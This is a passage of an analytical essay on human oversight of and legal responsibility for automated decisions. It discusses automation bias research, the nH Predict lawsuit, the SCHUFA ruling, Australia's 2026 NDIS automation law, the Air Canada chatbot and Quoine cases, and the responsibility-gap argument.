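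At a Senate hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the assessors were for if they could not override the tool. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that he was told they are there to run it. Assessors have more influence than this answer suggests. One who fails to notice that a polite, well-dressed man can no longer manage his medicines may lower his funding. But she uses her judgement before the decision, when she fills in the form, and she cannot change the result the tool calculates from her answers.

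### A target for agreement

An employer can formally allow staff to disagree with a program and still penalise them when they do. A lawsuit alleges that this happened with nH Predict, a program used by a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. The program compares someone who has left hospital with records of earlier patients and predicts how many days of care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre the patient will need.

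Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees in 2023. They reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the number of days the program predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, a case manager who gave one patient an extra week would have had to shorten other patients' stays.

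The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 with other patients. The family says the insurer stopped paying for his care after 19 days of therapy, and that they then paid for about a year until he died. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict only helps staff and families plan care, and that physicians make the coverage decisions under the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

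The complaint alleges that the program has an error rate of 90 per cent, because patients who appealed against refusals won about nine times in ten. These appeals are weak evidence of the overall error rate, because the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and they probably have some of the strongest cases. Still, many refusals were overturned on appeal even though a physician had supposedly reviewed them.

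In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would decide on their coverage, so the dispute is partly about whether a physician who signs a refusal has decided it. If the allegations about the target are true, the case managers had the patient in front of them, the training to assess him and the formal power to disagree, but they could not use that power often without losing their jobs.

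### Measuring the person's share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

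*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The person's share of responsibility for an outcome *Z* is then

share = *H*(*Z* | machine) / *H*(*Z*).

The person's share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, inferred and recommended, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. The share is 0 if the machine's part is enough to predict the outcome every time, and 1 if it doesn't help predict the outcome at all.

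Suppose the agency grants half of all claims and refuses half, so the total uncertainty is one bit. The officer departs from the program's recommendation in 5 per cent of cases, equally often in each direction. Someone who knows the recommendation still has an uncertainty of −(0.05 log₂ 0.05 + 0.95 log₂ 0.95), or about 0.29 bits, so the officer's share is 0.29. If she departs in 1 per cent of cases, her share is about 0.08. The share is larger than the rate of departures because her rare departures are hard to predict.

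Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final choice to an operator. They assumed the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has some information the machine lacks. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, by a standard statistical measure, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. Her share is this small even though she can overrule the machine every time, because a rational operator will seldom do so.

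The operator's share of the influence rises if she and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is. It is the same whether the weapon waits for her approval (in the loop) or fires unless she stops it (on the loop), provided she has time to do either. In practice she may not have time, but the result undermines the idea that a person in the loop always has more influence than a person on it. Douer and Meyer warn that as machines improve, organisations may keep people in the loop merely to satisfy a regulation.

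### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two experiments with students that tested whether people behave as the formula predicts. In the larger one, 60 students played quality inspectors. They saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the "defective" ones, which tended to be taller. A red or green light showed how a machine had classified each item.

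The researchers gave half of the students a hard version of the task and the rest an easier one. Everyone worked with both a weak machine, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 per cent of the time. The two versions of the task put the students' own ability at levels matching those of the two machines. Afterwards the students answered questions about how much they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

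| Student | Machine | Calculated share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The calculation was close in most cases but badly wrong when weak students used a strong machine. These students overrated their own ability and overruled the machine so often that they would have scored better by always obeying the light. Their sense of how much they contributed followed the same pattern as their measured shares, but depended more on how good the machine seemed than on how much they had actually added.

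In the second experiment, 30 weak students used two equally capable machines. One matched their priorities. Designers had set the other to let almost no defective item through, so it also flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. The students' measured share was 43 per cent with the first machine and 85 per cent with the second. A claims officer who noticed that her program gave little weight to wrongful refusals might likewise take back control of her decisions, if her manager let her.

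Sorting rectangles on a screen is very different from deciding claims. The students had nothing else to do, saw the evidence every time and learned immediately whether they had been right, which a claims officer may never find out.

### Why a share of information is not a share of blame

An officer's share measures how unpredictable her decisions are to someone who knows the program's recommendations. It does not measure blame, so an officer with a share of 0.08 does not necessarily deserve 8 per cent of it. An imaginary officer who reads every file closely and agrees with the program each time has a share of zero, because anyone who knew the recommendation could have predicted her decision. An officer who clicks "approve" without reading anything also has a share of zero. One who ignores both the file and the program and tosses a coin has a share of one.

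The formula measures how far a person's choices depart from what one would predict from the machine's output, regardless of how good her reasons were. Douer and Meyer call this causal responsibility and distinguish it from moral responsibility and liability.

A low share can also count either for or against someone. Suppose the officer had 20 minutes, the neurologist's letter and a manager who welcomed disagreement, yet approved the refusal without reading it. The woman with multiple sclerosis could then rightly complain that the officer's share was zero. But if the officer had only one minute and no letter, the same share would be a defence. Whether to blame the officer depends on the conditions for real approval, which the formula does not include.

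The share is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to determine who was at fault in a single case. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds a separate score for how reasonable a person's action was, given what she knew. If the expected value of her action was *d* units below that of the best available action, the score is *e*^(−*d*), so the best action scores 1 and an action one unit worse scores about 0.37.

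Their opening example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a rogue trader in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive resigned. Many such systems raise frequent false alarms, so ignoring one warning may have been reasonable even though the result was terrible. The score reflects that idea, but its value depends on the unit used to measure harm. A mistake that is one unit worse than the best action becomes ten units worse if the unit is a tenth of the size, and its score falls almost to zero.

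### Accepting the machine's answer and adopting it

Those students overruled a machine they should have trusted, but people in many other experiments have shown the opposite fault, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, with or without a computer aid. When the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds of the students followed the recommendation.

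Experts are less likely than novices to accept a machine's mistakes, but they still often do. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 46 per cent.

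Paying attention is not enough either. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object, according to a column in The Straits Times. Trent Victor and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, found that drivers crashed even with their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

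These results can be reconciled with the rectangle study. The students had to look at each rectangle anyway, so forming their own opinion took no extra effort. Checking gauges or rereading a scan takes work, and that work seems pointless when the machine is usually right.

In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school described a stronger effect they call *cognitive surrender*, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". In their experiments, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, participants solved puzzles that had a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants scored about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points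 lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made them more confident. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they were doing reduced the effect but did not remove it.

"Surrender" may be a harsh word for some of this. If a chatbot is nearly always right, trusting it on a puzzle is a sensible way to save effort, and the participants had no reason to suspect sabotage. But the finding complicates any test that depends on what the approver was thinking. The majority in *Pintarich* looked for a mental process of reaching a conclusion. An officer who has adopted the program's answer could honestly testify that she concluded the woman was fit for work, and she and the court might both fail to notice that the conclusion came from the program.

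### Whether the pair does better than either alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). They found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, while creative tasks, such as producing a text or an image, showed some signs of gains. These results give some reason to doubt a common defence of human approval, that a person and a machine together will catch each other's mistakes.

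When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

When only two answers are possible, overruling a program raises accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are right. Suppose a program is right about 90 claims in 100, and an officer overrules it 15 times, correcting 5 of its 10 mistakes and reversing 10 of its correct answers. She has caught half of its errors, but accuracy has fallen from 90 percent to 85. A more accurate program is harder to improve on, because there are fewer mistakes to find among more correct answers.

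The agency might still prefer the pair if the five mistakes she corrected were wrongful refusals and the ten she added were wrongful payments. The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide little direct evidence about current systems. Machines have improved a great deal since then, so a person's approval probably now lowers accuracy in more tasks. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, the radiologist read the scan herself and drew on her own training.

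### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, drew a political conclusion from evidence of this kind. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that ask for a person to oversee or approve what an algorithm recommends. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
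2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do this job. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, or overrule it when it is right.
3. So the condition gives little protection.
4. It does, however, make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to use, and it moves the blame from the agency and the developer to the person who approves.
5. Governments should therefore not treat human oversight as a reason to permit an algorithm.

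Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan and reject it.

The second step is open to challenge, because oversight sometimes works. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault made their program display wrong risk scores for some families. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They could see other records about the family and had the authority to disagree, which is more than the rehired claims officer can do in her one minute.

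Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), list four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and the right intentions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to keep people from accepting an AI's advice uncritically. Some of their 199 participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's, or wait for its advice. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who saw the advice immediately with an explanation. But they liked these designs least, and an agency that bought its program to save time may also object to them.

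Another design comes from airport security, where screening software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. This keeps the screeners alert and records how many of the false weapons they catch. An agency that handles claims could test its officers the same way, by mixing in files where it knows the machine's recommendation is wrong. If the officers approve nine out of ten of those, their approval of the other files is very weak evidence that those recommendations are right.

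Green could welcome these methods, since he asks for evidence that oversight works and they would produce some. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when the evidence is poor. A weak check is better than none if the agency is going to use the algorithm anyway, but worse if the promise of a check persuaded the legislature to allow the algorithm. Which of these applies depends on the politics of each case. Australia's experience suggests that governments do not always need the promise, because the department adopted its home care tool while openly removing the assessors' power to override it.

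### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant automated decisions. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so for a long time organisations seemed able to avoid it by adding a person to give token approval. Douer and Meyer predicted that institutions would do this, and that the people they added would contribute very little.

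The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case like this in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender decided whether to lend.

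The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always leads to a refusal. The judges added that if only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could question the lender, which generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, but could not use the same rights against SCHUFA, which does know.

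Under the ruling, the decision is made earlier, when the outcome becomes nearly certain. If the same reasoning applied to the claims office, the officer's click would not turn the program's refusals into human decisions, even though her name was on the letters.

Article 22 still allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or when the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, it also entitles the person to human intervention. But whoever intervenes may also just approve what the machine decided, unless they have time, information, competence and the freedom to disagree.

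The court did not say how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. A lender whose staff override the score in one case in a hundred would probably fall under the rule. The outcome is less clear if they override it in one case in ten. The staff might have real influence, or the lender might have told them to override a few scores a week to create a record of human involvement. The rate alone would not show which, so a court would have to ask what the staff knew about the applicants whose scores they overrode.

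## When the law treats a machine's output as a person's decision

In the SCHUFA case, the judges treated a score as the decision, rather than anything the lender's staff did with it. Legislatures can do the reverse and provide that a computer's output counts as an official's decision even if no official saw it. Lawyers call this a *deeming provision*, a rule that requires courts to treat something as true whether or not it is.

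Suppose the statute on disability payments provides that the program's decisions are "taken to be decisions of the Secretary", the head of the department. If the program then refuses the woman with multiple sclerosis, the refusal has legal force, and no judge needs to ask, as the judges did in *Pintarich*, whether anybody reached a conclusion. This helps both the agency and the woman, who usually needs a decision before she can appeal. She also needs somebody to take to court. Australia's constitution protects the High Court's power to issue orders against "an officer of the Commonwealth", and a computer program is not an officer.

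Nobody read her neurologist's letter, and the provision doesn't change that or make the refusal lawful. If the Secretary would have broken the law by ignoring the letter, the refusal is also unlawful, because the law treats it as the Secretary's.

### Delegation between officials

Long before computers existed, courts attributed decisions to people who had not made them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of an English factory that the government had taken over for the war complained that a civil servant had made the decision and the minister had never considered their case. Lord Greene, the senior judge, replied that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one in person. The civil servant's decision was legally the minister's, and the minister had to answer for it to Parliament.

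Australian law has a similar rule for formal delegation. Under the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, what a delegate does counts as done by the person who delegated the power. If a power depends on an official's opinion or state of mind, such as a power to pay a claim when "satisfied" that it is genuine, the delegate may act on her own opinion instead of the official's.

That substitution is harder when the delegate is a program, for the reasons that divided the judges in *Pintarich*. Also, nobody can discipline a program afterwards the way the civil servant's superiors could have disciplined him.

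### Australia's computer provisions

By 2024, Australian federal statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make administrative decisions. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) give this figure in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They complain that legislators added the provisions one at a time, many without safeguards.

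Newer provisions are supposed to follow the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which the government's legislative drafters updated in March. Under this guidance to departments, a system needs express legal authority before it can make an administrative decision. The statute must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, usually by providing that the decision "is taken to be made" by that person. The note also lists an agency that is a legal person in its own right among the usual nominees, which slightly undermines the requirement for a natural person. The drafters say their notes are not official policy.

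The nominee is normally a senior official, such as a minister or the head of an agency. In aged care it is an office-holder called the System Governor, who is responsible for what automated programs do and can override them, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Automating administrative processes*. A senior nominee has the power to fix a faulty program but is unlikely to have heard of any particular claimant.

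### The 2026 disability insurance law

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced that bill in May 2026, mainly to slow spending growth and reduce fraud, but one part deals with automation.

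That part lets the chief executive of the agency running the scheme arrange for programs to take "administrative action". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that this includes exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming "a state of mind". Whatever the program does is "treated, for all purposes," as something the chief executive did.

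In the memorandum's example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it arrived in time and in the right form. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so a program needs special authority to make this decision, even if it only compares two dates. Granting that authority does not imply that Parliament thought computers have minds.

The process for automating a judgement of this kind has several steps:

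1. The chief executive writes a document, called a standard operating procedure instrument, which lists particular circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each.
2. The circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect.
3. The chief executive must be satisfied that the listed outcomes are consistent with how he or she could have decided.
4. The program applies the list, and any case that does not fit goes to a person.

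For example, the program might approve a piece of equipment if it costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. As with Williamson's umbrella rule, attributing the result to the person who adopted the rule is not pure fiction, because the chief executive has at least considered cases of that kind. The law seems to leave little room for a program trained on old files, because nobody could write down in advance which outcome it would reach in which circumstances.

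A fixed list is poorly suited to exercising a discretion, however. Courts generally expect officials with a discretion to stay open to unusual cases, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns departments that Senate committees look for systems that apply set criteria inflexibly. Suppose the program rejects any claim that would take a participant over her funding limit, and one participant is over the limit because somebody defrauded her. According to the memorandum, a person would probably decide such a case. But the program first has to identify the case, and it can't do so from the total alone, because the total doesn't show why she is over the limit.

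### The government's reasons and the institute's objections

The government's main argument is the volume of claims. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many of them already with the help of computers. At one second per claim, a chief executive would need more than a week of nonstop work to get through a single day's claims. Nobody thinks the chief executive decides these claims personally, and the agency says its staff could not process them by hand either.

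The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do, but failing to take those steps does not invalidate what the program did. The government's reason is that doubts about the validity of thousands of decisions a day could interrupt payments to people who depend on them. Courts can still overturn a decision for other legal errors, but a claimant cannot win merely by proving that nobody tested the program properly.

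Brennan and colleagues object first to automating discretion at all. They believe no earlier Australian law had expressly allowed it, and argue that disabled people's circumstances rarely fit fixed categories. The requirement for objective circumstances partly answers this objection, but they do not think a document written by the chief executive is a strong enough safeguard. They also worry that the minister can add any other provision of the scheme's main Act to the list that programs may apply. For provisions that involve judgement, the minister need only be satisfied that doing so is appropriate. They point out that the whole scheme could, in theory, be automated this way.

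Their most practical objection is about correcting mistakes. If a program's decision is wrong, the chief executive can substitute a better one and backdate it, but cannot delegate this power to staff. The government says this keeps responsibility with the chief executive. Brennan and colleagues reply that it creates a bottleneck, especially since nothing obliges the chief executive to consider a request. A simple calculation supports them. If programs handled all 660,000 daily claims and got only one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have 66 mistakes to correct every day. Participants can also complain or, for some decisions, ask for a review, so the chief executive would not have to handle all 66.

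Brennan and colleagues also noticed a problem with review. The scheme's existing rules bar officials from reviewing decisions they were involved in, so if the law treats every automated decision as the chief executive's, the chief executive would seem unable to review any of them. The memorandum describes a subsection that removes this obstacle. The exception makes sense, because the existing rule is meant to stop people from defending their own earlier judgement, and the chief executive never made one. But it means that the law holds the chief executive responsible for having made the decision, yet treats them as uninvolved when they review it.

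Their larger worry about review is a planned tool for assessing how much support each person needs. Government consultation papers describe the assessment as an "input" to a decision rather than a decision. Brennan and colleagues take this to mean that the appeals tribunal could order a new assessment but could no longer change the plan itself. They report that the agency's decision changed in 73 per cent of cases taken to the tribunal in 2024–25. As with the nH Predict appeals, this is not an overall error rate, but it suggests that the tribunal's powers matter. A deeming provision doesn't help a claimant if the step that settled her case doesn't count as a decision.

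### What Parliament passed

The institute wanted a general bar on automating discretion, no power for the minister to add provisions, and a right for ordinary staff to correct mistakes, but it got none of these. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) sets out what the House of Representatives instead agreed on 1 July. The chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review of the whole law must consider, among other things, its effect on appeal rights.

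The Senate made further amendments on 18 August, but those in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concern matters such as fraud, debts and whistleblowers, not automation. Parliament passed the bill the next day, and the Governor-General signed it on 20 August. The Federal Register of Legislation lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force.

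The National Disability Insurance Agency's web page *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), current as of 1 December, lists automation among the changes already in effect. The agency says that people will continue to make complex or discretionary decisions, "such as on plans". That is the agency's intention, but the Act would let a minister add planning decisions later. According to the memorandum, the government has not yet decided whether to automate any of them.

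Since 2017, Germany's general statute on administrative procedure has allowed a fully automatic decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. The Australian law, by contrast, allows decisions that involve discretion or judgement to be automated once the chief executive has turned the judgement into fixed rules. The practical difference may be small while the rules cover things like dates and price limits, but it would grow if a minister extended them to how much care somebody needs.

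### The airline and its chatbot

In private disputes, courts also have to decide who is responsible for a machine's output, usually without a statute that specifies who. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot's answer was that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt applied after his trip, and Air Canada refused him the reduction.

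In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. He awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

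Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are usually liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work. The tribunal therefore didn't need to decide whether chatbots resemble employees. It assessed whether the company, rather than the chatbot, had been careful. Its decision does not bind other courts, and a company with more at stake than 650 dollars would probably have argued the case more fully.

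### Whose knowledge counts

Attribution is harder when a case depends on what somebody knew. *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, involved trades between computer programs on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine's staff cut off a program that supplied outside prices. The exchange's software then classified some customers who had traded with borrowed money as no longer having enough to cover their loans, and it automatically bought the currency ether on their behalf to close their positions.

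The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose own program could not find enough prices to work from. The program used a default price the programmer had set, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the law of mistake. Under that law a contract can fail if one side is badly mistaken about a term and the other side knows it. No person at B2C2 knew anything about these trades when they happened, because everybody involved was a computer program. The majority reasoned roughly like this:

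1. The programs were deterministic, meaning that they always produced the same output from the same input and had no knowledge of their own.
2. The relevant knowledge therefore had to be a person's, and the obvious person was the programmer who had set the default price.
3. The question was whether, at any time from writing the program until the trades, he had known or foreseen that anyone accepting that price would be doing so by mistake.
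4. He had set the price as a precaution for times when market data ran out, without any such thought, so the contracts stood.

Jonathan Mance, a retired British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he had no doubt that such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. An advantage of this test is that it doesn't depend on what one man had in mind when he typed in a number. Its drawback is that it requires imagining a human trader at the screen, when the firms had chosen to trade by computer so that nobody had to be there.

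The majority's method also depends on asking what the programmer foresaw. A programmer who writes a default price can explain why he chose it. But if a program learns its own pricing strategy from past trades, the programmer may not have thought about any particular price, and will nearly always have foreseen nothing about it. The court was dealing with deterministic programs and left other kinds for a later case.

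The United Nations body for international trade law, UNCITRAL, offered countries a more general solution in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template that has no force until a country adopts it. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. Between the parties, the system's action is attributed to whoever they agreed on or, if they made no agreement, to the person who used the system for that purpose. If a party could not reasonably have expected its own system's action, and the other party knew or should have known this, the other party cannot rely on that action.

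The article on surprises is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's, because it includes what a party ought to have known. It would also work for a program that had learned its own strategy, since nobody has to investigate a programmer's thoughts. It does not remove every difficulty in a case like *Quoine*. B2C2's staff found out about the trades only afterwards, so the judges would still have had to decide when the firm should have known.

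### Abbott's case for equal treatment

These rules all attribute a machine's conduct to a person. Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, goes further in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), arguing that the law should not discriminate between people and AI when they do the same task. He calls this principle *AI legal neutrality*. He worries that unequal rules push people towards the worse option. For instance, a company may automate a job to save payroll taxes even when the worker is better at it. He does not claim that machines are persons or deserve rights.

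The same problem occurs in the opposite direction with accidents. A human driver normally pays for injuries she causes through carelessness, known as *negligence*. Even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, which is *strict liability*. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure 100 people, 60 of them through carelessness, and driverless cars injure 70, all because of defects. If each injury costs $50,000, the drivers owe $3 million and the manufacturers owe $3.5 million. The manufacturers owe more even though their cars injured 30 fewer people, which could delay the cars' adoption.

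Abbott proposes that once a manufacturer has shown that its self-driving car is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the car's driving by the standard they apply to human drivers. The manufacturer would then pay only if the car did something that a reasonable driver would not have done. He suggests that courts should eventually hold human drivers to the standard of a reasonable machine.

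One objection is that some of those 70 injured people would receive nothing. A manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents over every car it sells, but an injured cyclist must bear it alone. Strict liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to remove defects that no court would blame on carelessness, and one correction can improve the whole fleet. Abbott could answer that high liability costs keep dangerous human drivers on the road. The question is then which effect is larger, and the invented numbers above don't show that.

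The reasonable-driver standard may not fit either, because machines and people make different mistakes. A car that is much safer than people overall might still brake hard for a drifting plastic bag and cause a collision that any learner driver would have avoided. The car did worse than a reasonable driver would have in that moment, even though replacing it with a person would lead to more injuries. Judging the car by its overall record would avoid this problem, but twenty years of good driving don't excuse a human driver's careless turn.

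Another question is when two tasks are the same. The claims officer and the program can both refuse a claim, but only the officer can object to a bad rule, and European data protection law deliberately treats their decisions differently. Abbott can accept such rules because he treats neutrality as a default that lawmakers can depart from for good reasons. This makes his principle easier to defend, but it also settles fewer disputes, since people who want different treatment usually think they have a good reason.

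Abbott also led a campaign to have an AI system called DABUS recognised as an inventor. The United Kingdom's Supreme Court refused in 2023 because under the Patents Act 1977 an inventor must be a natural person. The judges were interpreting the Act and did not decide whether a machine can invent something or whether Parliament should change the law.

### Fault and defect

Someone harmed by a machine may lose a negligence claim but win a strict product liability claim for the same harm. Suppose a driverless delivery van hits a cyclist at dusk because its software mistook her for a road sign. If she sues for negligence, she has to show that some person or company was careless. She loses if the engineers ran every test that was standard at the time and the delivery firm installed every update. If she sues over a defective product, the court asks whether the van was as safe as the public is entitled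 to expect, and she may well win even if everyone was careful.

The delivery firm can also be at fault when the van has no defect. The van might hit her because the firm sent it out with mud on its cameras, despite a warning on the dashboard. Neither claim requires a court to find that the van decided anything, let alone that it decided as a driver would.

The European Union has rewritten its rules on defective products with machines like this in mind. A directive adopted in 2024 will replace one from 1985 for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider, among other things, the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. An injured person can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes her case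 excessively difficult to prove and a defect is likely, the court must presume there was one unless the company shows otherwise.

Those presumptions matter because an injured person can rarely work out why a trained program misread a camera image. The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025, so each country's own law still largely governs negligence. The contrast with human drivers is weaker than Abbott's argument suggests. In Germany, for example, the keeper of an ordinary car is already liable for most injuries it causes, even if nobody drove carelessly.

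This would be of little help to the woman who lost her flat, because the directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not lost income on its own. Her best option is still to appeal against the refusal, which she can do only if the law recognises the refusal as somebody's decision.

### A device with conditions

The law treats a machine's output as a person's decision mostly to keep someone answerable for it. A deeming provision gives a program's output the same legal force whether the program is a simple date check or the most sophisticated model available. *Carltona* similarly treated a civil servant's decision as the minister's, though nobody doubted that the civil servant had a mind. Admiralty courts have long let people sue a ship and have it seized until somebody pays, even though nobody thinks the ship itself broke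 a promise.

How a machine works matters mainly when a legal rule depends on someone's knowledge or reasons. The majority in *Quoine* could look to the programmer's knowledge only because the program did exactly what he had written. The Australian law requires objective circumstances for a similar reason, so that the chief executive can know in advance what the program will do in their name. When nobody can know this, the law can still make a person answerable for the decision, but that person will be less and less able to explain why the machine made it.

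## The argument that no one is responsible for a machine's decision

A statute that makes a chief executive answerable for a refusal nobody foresaw does not make her deserve blame for it. Some philosophers think that for a growing number of machine decisions, nobody deserves blame. If they are right, no statute can make those decisions equivalent to a human operator's in responsibility.

### Matthias and the learning machine

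Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its name in 2004. He began with how people divide responsibility for ordinary devices. The manual, written or unwritten, describes what a device will do, and whoever uses it as described accepts responsibility for the result. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the fault is the manufacturer's. Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement, because no manual can describe what they will do. In premises:

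1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot do this, because the machine goes on changing its own rules after they have sold it.
3. Its operators cannot do it either, since they did not set those rules and often cannot read them.
4. The machine itself is not a fitting target of blame.
5. So when the machine does harm in a way it has learned, nobody is responsible.

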